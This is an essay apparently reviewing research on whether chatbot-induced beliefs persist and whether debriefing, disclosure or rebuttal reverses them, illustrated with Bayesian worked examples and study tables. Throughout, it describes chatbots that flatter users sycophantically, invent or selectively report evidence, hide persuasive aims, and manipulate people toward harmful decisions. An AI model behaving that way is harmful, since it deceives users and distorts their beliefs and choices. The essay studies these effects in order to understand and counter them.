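McGrath (2007), in *Memory and epistemic conservatism*, rejects preservationism with a different example. In it, you believe that Hannibal fought in the third Punic War. You got this from your six-year-old son, whom you had good reason to doubt, but you have since forgotten where you got it. The belief is false and badly formed, but it now seems to you like all your other knowledge of ancient history, and McGrath thinks it would make no sense to abandon this one belief and keep the rest. He allows that you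 might deserve blame for having the belief, because you formed it carelessly, but not for retaining it.

McGrath adds that if a person has forgotten the source of a belief, even very strong evidence against that source may not make it rational to give up the belief. You could learn that your son invents history and still have no reason to reconsider your belief about Hannibal. Similarly, chatbot users who have forgotten which beliefs came from the chatbot can accept a true warning about it and still have no reason to revise those beliefs.

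But a person who has talked to one chatbot every day for months knows roughly how much of her recent thinking came from it, even if she can't trace a particular belief. That knowledge gives her a reason for doubt that the believer in Hannibal lacks.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, lets us put numbers on these cases. Suppose the tenant initially thinks there is a 10% chance that mould is causing her headaches, or odds of 1 to 9. The chatbot then sends five messages supporting that explanation. She takes each message to be twice as likely if mould is the cause as if it isn't, so each one doubles the odds. After five messages, the odds are 32 to 9.

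| Situation | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conversations | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| After five supportive messages | 32 to 9 | 78% |
| The chatbot falls silent | 32 to 9 | 78% |
| She learns it would have agreed whatever the truth | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| She judges that two messages were independent evidence | 4 to 9 | 31% |

The chatbot's silence shouldn't change her estimate, because it is equally likely whether or not mould is to blame. If she learns that the chatbot would have agreed with her anyway, she should return to 10%, because each message was then just as likely if the theory was false and should never have moved the odds. She might keep some of the increase if, for example, one message referred her to an inspector's report that she read for herself, and another suggested a week away, during which her headaches stopped. These facts don't depend on the chatbot's honesty.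 If each still doubles the odds, she should end at 31%, so giving up the whole increase would also be a mistake.

The tenant may also doubt the disclosure, as *Gilbert Harman Change in View* (Johnson, 1988) suggests Karen might. If she is two-thirds sure that the chatbot agrees with everyone, and would otherwise trust all five messages, she should take a weighted average of the two results, which is about 33% (two-thirds of 10% plus one-third of 78%).

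All these corrections require her to know what the chatbot contributed. Suppose she remembers five arguments for the mould theory but wrongly thinks three came from her own reading. She discounts only the other two and ends at odds of 8 to 9, or 47%, when she should be at 10%. She can also discard too much. If her doctor gave her a sixth, independent argument of equal strength and she discards it with the rest, she falls to 10% when she should be at odds of 2 to 9, or 18%.

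The belief is harder to correct if she remembers only that she is fairly sure. To undo the update she has to divide the odds by 32, but she no longer remembers that number, so she can only estimate. If she thinks the belief is equally likely to have come entirely from the chatbot or from sound sources, she should settle on 44%, halfway between 10% and 78%. In each of these cases she reasons correctly from what she remembers, but may still keep much of a belief that the chatbot gave her no good reason to hold.

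### Can a perfect reasoner be misled?

The tenant's mistake during the conversations was to treat agreement as evidence. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated users who make no errors of calculation and forget nothing, to see whether a sycophantic chatbot could still mislead them. The user is unsure about a yes-or-no question and begins at 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

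1. The user states an opinion, picking each side as often as her current confidence in it would suggest.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. It reports one of them. An impartial reply is a true one chosen at random, while a sycophantic reply is whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, even if the chatbot has to make it up.
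4. She updates by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies from none to all, and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user reached 99% confidence in the false answer. A spiral starts when the user happens to express the false answer, receives support for it, and so becomes more likely to express it again. This can happen even though the chatbot isn't designed to persuade her of either answer.

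A modified version of the chatbot could report only true evidence, though it still chose which evidence to report. A modified version of the user suspected sycophancy from the start and tried to work out how common it was as she went along.

| | Chatbot can invent evidence | Chatbot reports only true evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuspecting user | Spirals increase with sycophancy, reaching half of all conversations | Fewer spirals, but more than with an impartial chatbot once 10% of replies are sycophantic |
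| Suspicious user | Far fewer; clearly above the impartial level when 10% to 50% of replies are sycophantic, then declining | Fewer than for the unsuspecting user, but clearly above the impartial level from 20% upwards |

A chatbot can mislead a user with only true statements by choosing which ones to report. If the user voices the false answer, at least one of the two pieces of evidence will support it 64% of the time. A chatbot that always flatters will report that piece, whereas an impartial one would report supporting evidence only 40% of the time. With these settings, once an unsuspecting user is more than about 71% confident in the false answer, the flattering chatbot will on average give her more evidence for it than against it.

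Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, found something similar in people. They asked 557 participants to guess the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6, which was that all three were even. When a chatbot gave further examples that fit the rule but were chosen to match each person's current guess, 8.4% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random examples. Only 5.9% found it with an ordinary chatbot that had no instructions about which examples to choose.

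Suspicion protects a user best when most of a chatbot's replies are sycophantic, because she notices that the evidence follows her opinions and stops relying on it. A chatbot that flatters her only some of the time is harder to catch, and one that also states only true facts is harder still. Chandra and colleagues point out that Allan Brooks kept spiralling even after he came to suspect his chatbot of sycophancy.

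The study's title makes the result sound more alarming than it is for the suspicious user. She has a correct picture of how the chatbot might behave, so a property of Bayes' rule limits her errors. Starting from 50%, she can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thought possible. The unsuspecting user has no such protection because, although she calculates ideally, she wrongly assumes that the chatbot is impartial. As the researchers say, even a small increase in such errors would affect many people if a billion use chatbots. They also regard their ideal user as an upper limit on how well real people could resist, but this is doubtful because a stubborn person who ignored the chatbot would never spiral.

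### After the simulated conversation stops

Chandra and colleagues end each simulation with the last message. The simulated user changes her mind only when a message arrives, so if the chatbot stopped sending messages, she would stay 99% confident forever. They assumed this, so it is not evidence that real delusions last.

A different assumption gives the opposite answer. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, describe the user's belief with the equation

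dH/dt = −Θ(H) + aH

Here H is the logarithm of the odds that the user gives the delusional view. Θ(H) is a pull back towards her own prior inclination, and a is the strength of the feedback, which depends on how much the chatbot echoes her and how much she enjoys it. When a is large enough, the belief settles at an extreme and only strong outside evidence will shift it. If the conversations stop, a falls to zero and the belief drifts back to where it would have been without them, so the retention share would eventually be zero. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) adds that each message's influence fades, but builds up when the next message arrives before the last has worn off. On that view, a long enough gap between conversations would limit this build-up.

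None of these studies tested which assumption fits real people, who also hear from friends, doctors and newspapers. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) criticises earlier models for leaving out such outside influences, any of which could weaken or reinforce a belief after the conversation with the chatbot ends.

In the simulations, an ideal user who learns afterwards that the chatbot always flattered her can reassess its messages. Suppose it reported only true evidence, she voiced the same false answer in each of 20 rounds, and 16 replies supported her while 4 did not. If she thought the chatbot was impartial, she would be 99% confident in her answer. Once she knows it chose facts to flatter her, she should give each supportive fact less weight, because it would usually have found one, and each contrary fact more weight, because it reported one only when it had no supportive fact to report. The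 same 20 messages now justify 75% confidence. If she remembers only the 16 supportive replies, she stays about 99% confident even after learning about the flattery.

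## Does telling people they were misled undo the change?

An ideal user who learns that a chatbot flattered her can reread its messages and give each one its proper weight. Psychologists have long needed to know how well real people do this, because they sometimes deceive volunteers and have a duty to undo the deception before the volunteers go home. David Holmes reviewed the early evidence in *American Psychologist* in 1976 and concluded that a careful debriefing could both convince people that what they had heard was false, which he called dehoaxing, and deal with how they felt about it.

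In the 1975 suicide-note experiment, process debriefing generally removed the false impressions that outcome debriefing had left partly in place. The difference makes sense if a participant with a high score had recalled times when she guessed a friend's mood correctly. Those memories are real, so learning that the score was false doesn't affect them. Learning how false impressions survive gives her a reason to discount the memories, because she looked for successes only after hearing that she was perceptive.

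McFarland, Cheam and Buehler (2007), in *The perseverance effect in the debriefing paradigm*, found a simpler remedy. Standard outcome debriefing tells a participant that her score was false but not that the test was bogus, so she may still think she would have done well on it. When the researchers told participants both things, the false impression disappeared, as it did after process debriefing. Outcome debriefing may therefore have failed in 1975 partly because it didn't tell participants that the test was bogus.

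Explaining how false beliefs form can help even people who don't know which of their beliefs are false. In *Rich false memories of autobiographical events can be reversed*, Oeberst, Wachendörfer and colleagues (2021) repeatedly interviewed 52 people about their childhoods, including two events per person that had never happened. By the third interview, the rate of false memories had reached 27% under mild suggestion and 56% under heavy suggestion. A new interviewer then explained that memories can come from sources such as family stories, and that repeated questioning can create false ones. The rates fell to about 15% and 25%, their levels at the first interview, while memories of real events were affected less. A year later, after a full debriefing, the rate was 5%.

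### Disclosure without an answer

Experiments with AI have produced less encouraging results. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, in which 2,582 people wrote short essays. In the first, 1,485 participants wrote about standardized testing. Some had an AI tool that suggested ways to continue their sentences, in phrases of about 24 words favouring the tests, which they could accept by pressing tab. Others wrote without help, and others read a list of the AI's arguments before writing.

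On a five-point scale, the people with the tool ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote without help. The list had a weaker effect. About 30% of the people with the tool accepted none of its words, and their attitudes shifted too.

The second experiment tested whether telling people about the bias would reduce the shift in their opinions. The researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people and, some weeks later, had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* quotes one of the questions, "Should the death penalty be illegal?" Some participants learned about the tool's bias before they wrote, and others immediately afterwards. According to Dolan, neither the warning nor the debriefing reduced the shift.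 Most people who saw the biased suggestions considered them reasonable and balanced, and denied that the tool had influenced their thinking.

A debriefing had a small effect in a shopping experiment. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue, using a search engine or a chatbot. They had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. When they instructed the chatbot to promote those books, 61.2% of its users chose one, compared with 22.4% of people using a search engine that put sponsored books at the top.

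Each shopper then decided whether to keep the book or take a dollar instead. After the researchers revealed the experiment's purpose and which books were sponsored, everyone decided again. In the main persuasion condition, about 152 of 404 shoppers had kept their book. After the debriefing, 26 of them took the dollar, while five people who had taken the dollar switched to the book. The share keeping a book fell from 37.6% to 32.4%. It also fell by about five points in two other conditions, one where the chatbot was instructed to hide its aim and one where shoppers saw a warning and "Sponsored" labels from the start. Among people who had used the search engine, it fell by 1.2 points, which could be due to chance.

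In the main condition, 83% of the shoppers who had kept a book still kept it, but this overstates how well the persuasion survived, because it includes people whose books were not sponsored and who had learned nothing against their choice. If sponsored books were as common among the 152 keepers as among all shoppers in that condition, about 93 keepers had one. If all 26 people who changed their minds were in that group, 28% of the group gave up their book and most still kept it.

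A deeper problem with using the second decision to test whether persuasion lasts is that debriefed shoppers could not exchange their book, even though the chatbot had influenced which book people chose. Someone who now wished she had picked another title might still prefer the book to a dollar, since the average price in the catalogue was $7.40. Sponsorship also did not indicate a bad book, because the researchers had assigned it at random.

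Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, studied advice instead. They had 488 people consult a chatbot that was secretly instructed to manipulate them towards a harmful aim, such as getting someone who asked about money to make high-risk decisions. For 238 of them, an interface called DISARM pointed out the chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation. The other 250 had an ordinary chat window. All participants rated the advice from 1 to 7, before and after the researchers told them about the chatbot's instructions and its aim.

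| Average rating of the advice (1–7) | Ordinary chat, before debriefing | Ordinary chat, after | DISARM, before debriefing | DISARM, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.91 | 3.93 | 3.76 | 3.15 |
| Well-rounded | 4.54 | 3.66 | 3.20 | 2.73 |
| Biased | 4.30 | 5.28 | 5.55 | 5.85 |
| Helpful | 4.74 | 4.09 | 3.70 | 3.29 |
| Plan to act on it | 4.24 | 3.63 | 3.23 | 2.81 |

In the ordinary chat group, the debriefing raised perceived bias by almost one point but lowered the intention to act on the advice by only 0.61. Even after the debriefing, this group rated the advice more favorably on every measure than DISARM users had before it, although the difference in accuracy was slight. Late disclosure may therefore not have fully made up for the lack of early disclosure.

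These ratings show what people thought of the advice, not what they believed about the subject. Smith and colleagues measured the belief the chatbot targeted only before the debriefing, so nobody knows how far it fell afterwards. There is also no correct rating to compare these averages with, since a manipulative adviser can still make some sound suggestions.

Trust in AI assistants in general also fell. In the ordinary chat group, agreement that such assistants are honest about what they are trying to do dropped from 5.03 before the study to 4.52 after the debriefing. A person can trust chatbots less in general and still believe some of what one of them told her.

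### Disclosure followed by rebuttal

Costello and colleagues corrected people much more thoroughly. Their participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and some then talked with a chatbot that argued it was true. Afterwards, these people read that the chatbot might have used false or fabricated information, and had to confirm that they understood this. They then talked with a fresh copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had the full transcript, including the first chatbot's instructions, and was told to identify and rebut each false claim.

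The first two of the four studies differed mainly in the chatbot that argued for the theory. Study 1 used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards almost entirely removed, and Study 2 used the standard version.

| Change in belief (0–100 scale) | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| After the case for the theory | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| After disclosure and rebuttal, from that peak | −19.2 | −15.4 |
| Final level compared with the start | −5.8 | −3.2 |

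(The columns do not add up exactly because the researchers adjusted the first figure for people's starting beliefs.)

Individual beliefs could change drastically. One participant in Study 2 wondered whether the government was spreading "chemtrails", supposed chemical trails from aircraft, to control people's behaviour. The participant's confidence that this was true went from 49% to 99% after the first conversation, then fell to 10% after the second. The second chatbot explained that the trails people see are ordinary contrails. This gave the participant another explanation for the trails, much as the arson story gave readers of the warehouse reports another cause for the fire.

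In Study 4, which used four newer models, Costello and colleagues again found that correction reversed the effect of arguments for a conspiracy theory. They also gave a corrective conversation to people who had heard a chatbot argue against their theory. Those people's belief in the theory stayed lower, so the correction did not simply undo any change the first chatbot had made.

### Why the results differ

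A debriefing about the writing assistant had no detectable effect, whereas the one about conspiracy theories more than reversed the change. One possible reason is that people who are told "this tool is biased" don't learn which of their thoughts to re-examine or how much to revise them.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, directly tested whether a more detailed notice helps. They had 1,500 UK adults discuss a policy with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. One group saw no notice, another saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the label along with the chatbot's actual instructions. The instructions named the position the chatbot would argue for and its method, and told it to conceal that it was trying to persuade. The chatbot was the same for everyone and had no information about which notice, if any,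 a person had seen.

Attitudes shifted by 12.6 points without a notice and 13.1 with the label, but by only 6.3 when people had read the instructions. Nearly everyone in the label group remembered the label, but it added no new information, since at least 98% of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI. People who read the instructions learned before the conversation what the chatbot was going to do to them, yet about half the effect remained.

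Smith and colleagues built an even more detailed interface. After the chatbot's third reply, the interface warned users that the chatbot could be manipulative. It then tagged manipulative replies, and users could click on one to see the manipulative phrase, the tactic, how it might affect them and what aim it might serve. Beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's aim, compared with 15.3 in the ordinary chat. Part of that reduction may have come from the chatbot's instructions to back off when a user resisted. Both experiments disclosed several things at once, so neither shows which detail mattered.

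| What people used | What they learned | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased writing assistant | Its suggestions were biased | Before or after writing | Attitudes shifted as much as without the news |
| Policy chatbot | It was an AI | Before and during the chat | Shift of 13.1 points, against 12.6 with no notice |
| Policy chatbot | Its position, method and orders to conceal its aim | Before and during the chat | Shift of 6.3 points |
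| Advice chatbot | Its tactics and hidden aims, reply by reply | During the chat | Shift of 3.3 points, against 15.3 with no disclosure |
| Shopping chatbot | The purpose of the study and which books were sponsored | After choosing | Share keeping a book fell by about 5 points |
| Conspiracy chatbot | It might have lied, then why its false claims were wrong | After the chat | Belief fell from 13.6 points above the start to 5.8 below |

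More detailed disclosures seem to work better in the table, but the best evidence comes from disclosures that people saw before or during a conversation. Someone who knows a chatbot's aim in advance can argue back while reading, whereas someone who learns it later has to reconsider arguments she has already accepted and may not remember exactly. No AI experiment in the table compared vague and specific debriefings after the conversation. The closest evidence is still McFarland and colleagues' finding that people gave up the impression once they knew that both the test and the score were bogus.

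Rebuttal is probably the most important difference, because it supplies reasons against the belief itself as well as reasons to distrust the speaker. But the conspiracy studies combined rebuttal with disclosure. They also used a second conversation tailored to what the person had just heard, whereas people in the other debriefings read a message. The extra time and attention might explain part of the fall. To separate these influences, researchers could randomly assign misled people to receive disclosure, rebuttal, both, or a conversation of equal length on an unrelated subject.

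People might also revise a belief more readily than a choice. A shopper who has picked a book has some reason to keep it whoever recommended it, but a person who believes in chemtrails because of invented evidence has no such reason to keep the belief. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the shopping experiment recorded only a choice and the conspiracy experiments recorded only a belief after the correction. The writing-assistant results suggest that it isn't the whole explanation, because debriefing failed there even though the researchers measured attitudes.

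Another possible explanation is whether people notice the influence. Someone who has just argued with a chatbot about chemtrails knows where the arguments came from, but someone who writes an essay with autocomplete feels that the essay is her own. If she thinks the tool had no effect on her, learning that it was biased gives her no reason to correct her views. Users who can no longer tell which of their beliefs came from a chatbot have the same problem, but with autocomplete it arises within minutes.

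In an interview with Dolan, Williams-Ceci lists three mechanisms that could make such influence hard to undo. People may adjust their attitudes to match what they have written, infer what they think from reading their own words, or think of the biased arguments more readily. In each case, the essay or the arguments would still be there after the debriefing. The experiments were not designed to distinguish the three mechanisms, and Williams-Ceci's team wonders whether a warning works only if it appears alongside the suggestions. Later results from DISARM are consistent with that idea.

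The shopping experiment offers a rough test of whether noticing bias at the time makes people more willing to reconsider later. Salvi and colleagues found that 14.6% of shoppers reported some bias when the chatbot hid its aim, 22.3% when it promoted books openly and 39.9% when there were warnings and labels. Yet the debriefing reduced the share keeping a book by about five percentage points in all three conditions. If noticing had a large effect, the reduction should have been greater in the conditions where more shoppers reported bias. However, most shoppers in every condition reported no bias, and the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

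### Were participants pleasing the experimenter?

After a debriefing, participants know which answer the researchers would like. In the conspiracy studies, participants had just confirmed they understood that they had probably been exposed to false claims, and a chatbot had then rebutted those claims. When the belief question appeared for the third time, some may have lowered their answer out of politeness or embarrassment.

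Costello and colleagues argue that such compliance is not a serious problem in online experiments. They also point out that the case for a conspiracy theory raised people's belief in it without a comparable rise in their willingness to post in its favour, though the pressure to comply should have been the same for both. This is a reasonable defence of the first rise in belief, but it does little to rule out compliance as a reason for the later fall, when participants had much clearer information about what the researchers thought.

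In the writing-assistant experiment, debriefed participants also knew that the researchers considered the suggestions biased, and they could easily have moved their answers back, but on average they did not. Debriefing therefore does not automatically lead people to give the answers they think researchers want, though a personal conversation might have more of this effect than a notice.

Researchers can hide the purpose of a study while they measure the original influence. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) delayed their main question about social media so that participants would be less likely to guess its purpose. Williams-Ceci's team, which included some of the same researchers, later mixed theirs with questions on unrelated topics. Neither method works after a debriefing that reveals the purpose. The shopping experiment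 got around this because participants expected to receive either the book or the dollar, depending on their final decision, so pleasing the researchers could mean giving up the one they preferred. That experiment also found one of the smaller effects of debriefing. For beliefs, a good test would be an apparently unrelated survey from a different research team some weeks later.

### What a fall below the starting point means

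People in the conspiracy studies ended up with weaker belief than they had at the start. If the second chatbot had only removed the first one's influence, their belief would have returned to its starting level, so something else must have reduced it further.

The most likely cause is ordinary persuasion. Only 26.5% of the claims supporting the theories in Study 1 were clearly false, and the conversations whose claims were most accurate still raised belief by 10.7 points. Correcting only the false claims should therefore have left much of the effect in place. The second chatbot presumably gave people reasons to doubt the theory as a whole, including some they would have found convincing even if nobody had misled them.

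People could also take the deception as evidence against the theory. If a chatbot that was allowed to say anything had to invent evidence for the theory, good evidence may be scarce. That inference is reasonable up to a point, but the chatbot might invent evidence for a true claim too, because inventing evidence is easier than finding it. Irritation at having been fooled could also lower belief by the same amount, without any such reasoning. The studies can't separate these causes.

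The false claims may still have had some lasting influence, even though people who were misled and then corrected ended below their starting point on average, giving a negative retention share. In Study 1, they ended 5.8 points below where they started, while people who heard only the case against their theory ended 12.1 points below. In Study 2, the figures were 3.2 and 12.9. People who had first heard the case in favour therefore ended about 6 to 10 points more inclined to believe. The comparison is imperfect, because the chatbot arguing only against the theory made the strongest case it could, while the correcting chatbot answered particular claims.

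The participants were also unusually easy to move in either direction. Costello and colleagues accepted only people whose initial confidence was between 25 and 75, and first conversations in Studies 1 and 2 typically lasted five to six minutes. Someone who has been certain for months may have repeated the theory to friends, made decisions because of it and worked out replies to the obvious objections.

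### Whether an immediate correction lasts

The AI experiments measured the effects of their debriefings within the same session, so they don't show whether a corrected belief later returns. It could if people forget the rebuttal sooner than the original claims. The one-year results from the false-memory study are encouraging, but they concern childhood events that people could dismiss entirely once they knew researchers had made them up. A conspiracy theory, by contrast, usually has supporters who keep arguing for it.

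In Study 1, the first conversation raised belief by 13.6 points and the correction lowered it by 19.2. Assuming these effects fade separately and belief would otherwise have stayed the same, people would still be 2.8 points below their starting point if half of each effect remained after some months. If half of the first effect remained but only 30% of the correction, they would be about 1 point above their starting point. Belief would climb back above its starting point only if the share of the correction that lasted was less than about 71% (13.6 ÷ 19.2) of the share of the original persuasion that lasted.

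## How much of the effect of one AI conversation is left weeks or months later?

Whether a corrected belief returns depends on how fast the persuasion and the correction each fade, which can't be measured in a single session. Several research teams have followed up with participants between a week and ten months after a conversation with an AI. The share of the original effect that remained ranged from about a tenth to all of it, partly because the teams asked about different things and calculated the share differently.

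### Ten months after a policy conversation

The longest follow-up comes from the 2026 study in which Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders. The human persuaders included ordinary survey workers, the best performers in a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and competitive debaters, four of whom were world champions. In September 2026 the researchers invited back everyone who had taken part, and 2,782 people again rated the British policies they had discussed. The median gap was ten months and the shortest was about five.

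Immediately after the conversations, the AI models had moved agreement by 12.9 points compared with a control group that chatted about something non-political. At follow-up, the difference was 1.9 points, or 14% of the original effect. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, or 5% of the original, and the remaining 0.4 points could be due to chance.

These percentages don't establish that AI persuasion fades more slowly. Given the margins of error at follow-up, the share of the effect that remained could be anywhere from 3% to 26% for the AI and from 0% to 26% for the humans. The evidence is clearer that the AI was still more persuasive than the humans at follow-up, by 1.5 points.

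Hackenburg and colleagues had some reason to expect the AI's effect to fade faster. Attitudes people adopt without much scrutiny tend to be less durable, and the AI gave its readers little time for scrutiny. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. But the follow-up showed no sign that the AI's effect faded faster.

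The researchers also argue that politeness is unlikely to explain an effect lasting months, since participants would have little reason to keep giving the answer they thought someone wanted. That is a good reason to think the remaining 1.9 points reflect a real change in opinion. The argument is weaker for the 11 points that disappeared, some of which may have been politeness or passing enthusiasm. If so, more than 14% of the real change survived.

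The true figure could be lower, because about three in ten participants did not return for the follow-up. If all of them had gone back to the views they would have held without the conversation, the average effect would be about 1.3 points (1.9 × 0.69), or 10% of the original. The team had not registered the follow-up in advance, but it reused the statistical models it had registered for the immediate results.

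Changes in behaviour were harder to detect later. In another experiment from the same study, people talked for about ten minutes with either Claude or a professional fundraiser, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to Claude gave 21p more than a control group, and those who had talked to a fundraiser gave 7p more. About four and a half months later, participants who returned got another £1 and chose again how much to give, and neither effect was detectable. The difference between the Claude and fundraiser groups had shrunk from 14.7p to 1.4p, but the margin of error reached 5p, so up to a third of the original difference might have remained.

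### Shorter follow-ups

The table compares these results with results measured after shorter delays. Effects are in points on a 100-point scale unless marked otherwise, and an asterisk means the remaining effect could be due to chance.

| Subject | Length of chat | Delay | Effect straight after | Effect at follow-up | Retention share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British policies, AI persuader | 14 minutes | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 | 1.9 | 14% |
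| British policies, human persuader | 14 minutes | 5 to 10 months | 7.3 | 0.4* | 5% |
| Charity donation, AI's lead over fundraisers | 10 minutes | 4.5 months | 14.7p | 1.4p* | 10% |
| Psychology myths, AI tutor | Three rounds | 2 months | 36.6 | 20.0 | 55% |
| US presidential candidates | 6 to 8 minutes | Over a month | About 2 to 4 | Under 1* | 26% |
| British political issues, GPT-4o | 9 minutes | 1 month | About 10 | About 4 | 36% to 42% |
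| Leniency towards moral offences | 5 minutes each | 2 weeks | 0.47 (9-point scale) | 0.47 (9-point scale) | 100% |
| Warmth towards Republicans | 5 minutes | 1 week | 9.8 | 1.0* | 11% |

The GPT-4o figures come from the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues. A month after discussing a political issue with the model, people still showed 36% of the effect of their first conversation and 42% of the effect of their second. The conversation moved people 2.94 points more than a written message did, or 41% more, which implies that its immediate effect was about 10 points.

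Together, the two policy studies suggest that most of the loss comes early. If a conversation lost 60% of its remaining effect every month, only 1% would be left after five months and almost nothing after ten, yet the later study still found 14% remaining. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and issues. A fast loss followed by a slow one could mean that everyone's opinion drifts back quickly and then settles, or that most people revert within weeks while a minority keep nearly all of the change.

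Following the same people several times would show more clearly how the effect changes over time. *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a University of Waterloo thesis, describes an experiment with follow-ups after one, seven and eighteen weeks. Participants discussed free trade or a legal market in kidneys with a chatbot built on GPT-3.5, an early model. The chatbot argued from consequences, argued from moral duties, appealed to emotion or told a story.

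All four approaches changed attitudes at first, and most of the changes remained after a week. At seven weeks only the stories still had a clear effect, but at eighteen weeks there was a lasting change when the four approaches were combined. Each approach probably had too few participants for a small remaining effect to be detected until the results were pooled, since an effect is unlikely to disappear and then return. The apparent advantage of stories may also be chance, because the type of argument made no reliable difference to persuasion overall.

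The thesis also reports that people who remembered the conversation vividly had changed their attitudes more, whereas remembering the argument accurately made no difference. This fits the idea that people can keep an opinion after forgetting the reasons for it. The result doesn't show that vivid memories preserve opinions, since changing someone's mind may itself make a conversation more memorable.

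### Voters and the persistence coefficient

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes a study of 2,306 Americans before the 2024 US presidential election. They rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100, named the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them, and explained why. They then had a three-round conversation with an AI that argued for one of the candidates.

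Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that Harris supporters who heard the case for Trump moved almost four points towards him, while Trump supporters who heard the case for Harris moved about 2.3 points towards her. More than a month later, 84% of participants answered a second survey.

At the end of the first session, Lin and colleagues told participants that the AI had been instructed to persuade them and that its messages were not impartial advice. Whatever effect remained at the second survey had therefore lasted through this disclosure and several weeks of an election campaign in which both sides were advertising.

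*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, reports that roughly a third of the effect persisted. That figure comes from a calculation that differs from the retention share, and later researchers have borrowed it. It uses each person's three answers: Y₀ before the conversation, Y₁ straight after it and Y₂ at follow-up. A regression, which fits the best straight-line relationship between them, then estimates

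Y₂ − Y₀ = b₀ + b₁(Y₁ − Y₀) + b₂Y₀

The persistence coefficient, b₁, measures how much later change the model predicts for each point of early change, among people who started from the same answer. For candidate preference it was 0.34. If two people started from the same answer and one moved 10 points further during the session, the model predicts that she would be 3.4 points further along a month later. When the researchers assumed that everyone who didn't return had gone back to their original answer, the coefficient fell to 0.25.

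Lin and colleagues chose this method because a direct comparison of the two groups often misses what remains of a small effect. They simulated experiments under 400 combinations of conditions in which part of the effect always persisted. The direct comparison was significant at follow-up in 41% of the combinations, and the persistence coefficient in 85%.

The coefficient is not a treatment effect, however, because participants were not randomly assigned to change their answers. They were randomly assigned to hear one candidate's case or the other's, so a difference between those two groups must come from the conversations or from chance. But someone who changed her answer may have already been wavering, and she might have given the same answer a month later without the AI.

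A second problem is that people's answers vary randomly even when their views don't change. Suppose a voter's real position stays at 53, but she answers 50 before the conversation and 56 after it. A month later her most likely answer is about 53, so she appears to have moved 6 points and kept 3 of them, a persistence of one half. In a group whose real positions have a standard deviation of 25, and whose answers vary around those positions with a standard deviation of 5, the coefficient would be about 0.49 even if no conversation had persuaded anyone. The simulations could not show this because they included random error only in the third answer.

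The study's figures for voting intentions show how far apart the two measures can be. These figures compare people who heard the case for Harris with people who heard the case for Trump.

| Voting intention | Difference straight after (percentage points) | Difference at follow-up | Retention share | Persistence coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would vote for Harris | 3.06 | 2.97 | 97% | 0.50 |
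| Would vote for Trump | 2.22 | 0.04 | 2% | 0.63 |

The higher coefficient, 0.63, belongs to the outcome on which almost no difference remained. The two results are compatible because the margin of error around the 0.04 is more than 2.5 points either way, wide enough to include the 1.4 points that the coefficient would predict. But the coefficient cannot replace the comparison between groups. For candidate preference, that comparison estimated that 26% of the effect survived, and the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The voter experiment is therefore consistent with about a quarter of the effect lasting and with none of it lasting.

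### Corrections of myths and conspiracy theories

AI conversations can also move people away from false beliefs, and the early results suggested that this kind of change was unusually durable. Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, summarise the best-known example, a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. More than two thousand people who believed a conspiracy theory had a three-round conversation with a language model that argued against it. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still present two months later. (The 20% is the size of the reduction, not the share of it that lasted.)

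Corbett and Tangen adapted the method to myths about psychology, such as that people use only 10% of their brains or that body language easily gives liars away. They recruited 375 people who believed at least one of 16 such myths. Some talked with Claude about the myth they believed most strongly, and Claude asked for their reasons and responded to those reasons. Others read a textbook-style passage about their strongest myth, and a control group chatted with Claude about something unrelated. The table shows average belief among those who answered every survey.

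| Belief in the strongest myth (0–100) | Before | Straight after | Ten days later | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tutor | 91 | 52 | 50 | 57 |
| Textbook passage | 93 | 62 | 64 | 66 |
| Unrelated chat | 89 | 85 | 78 | 75 |

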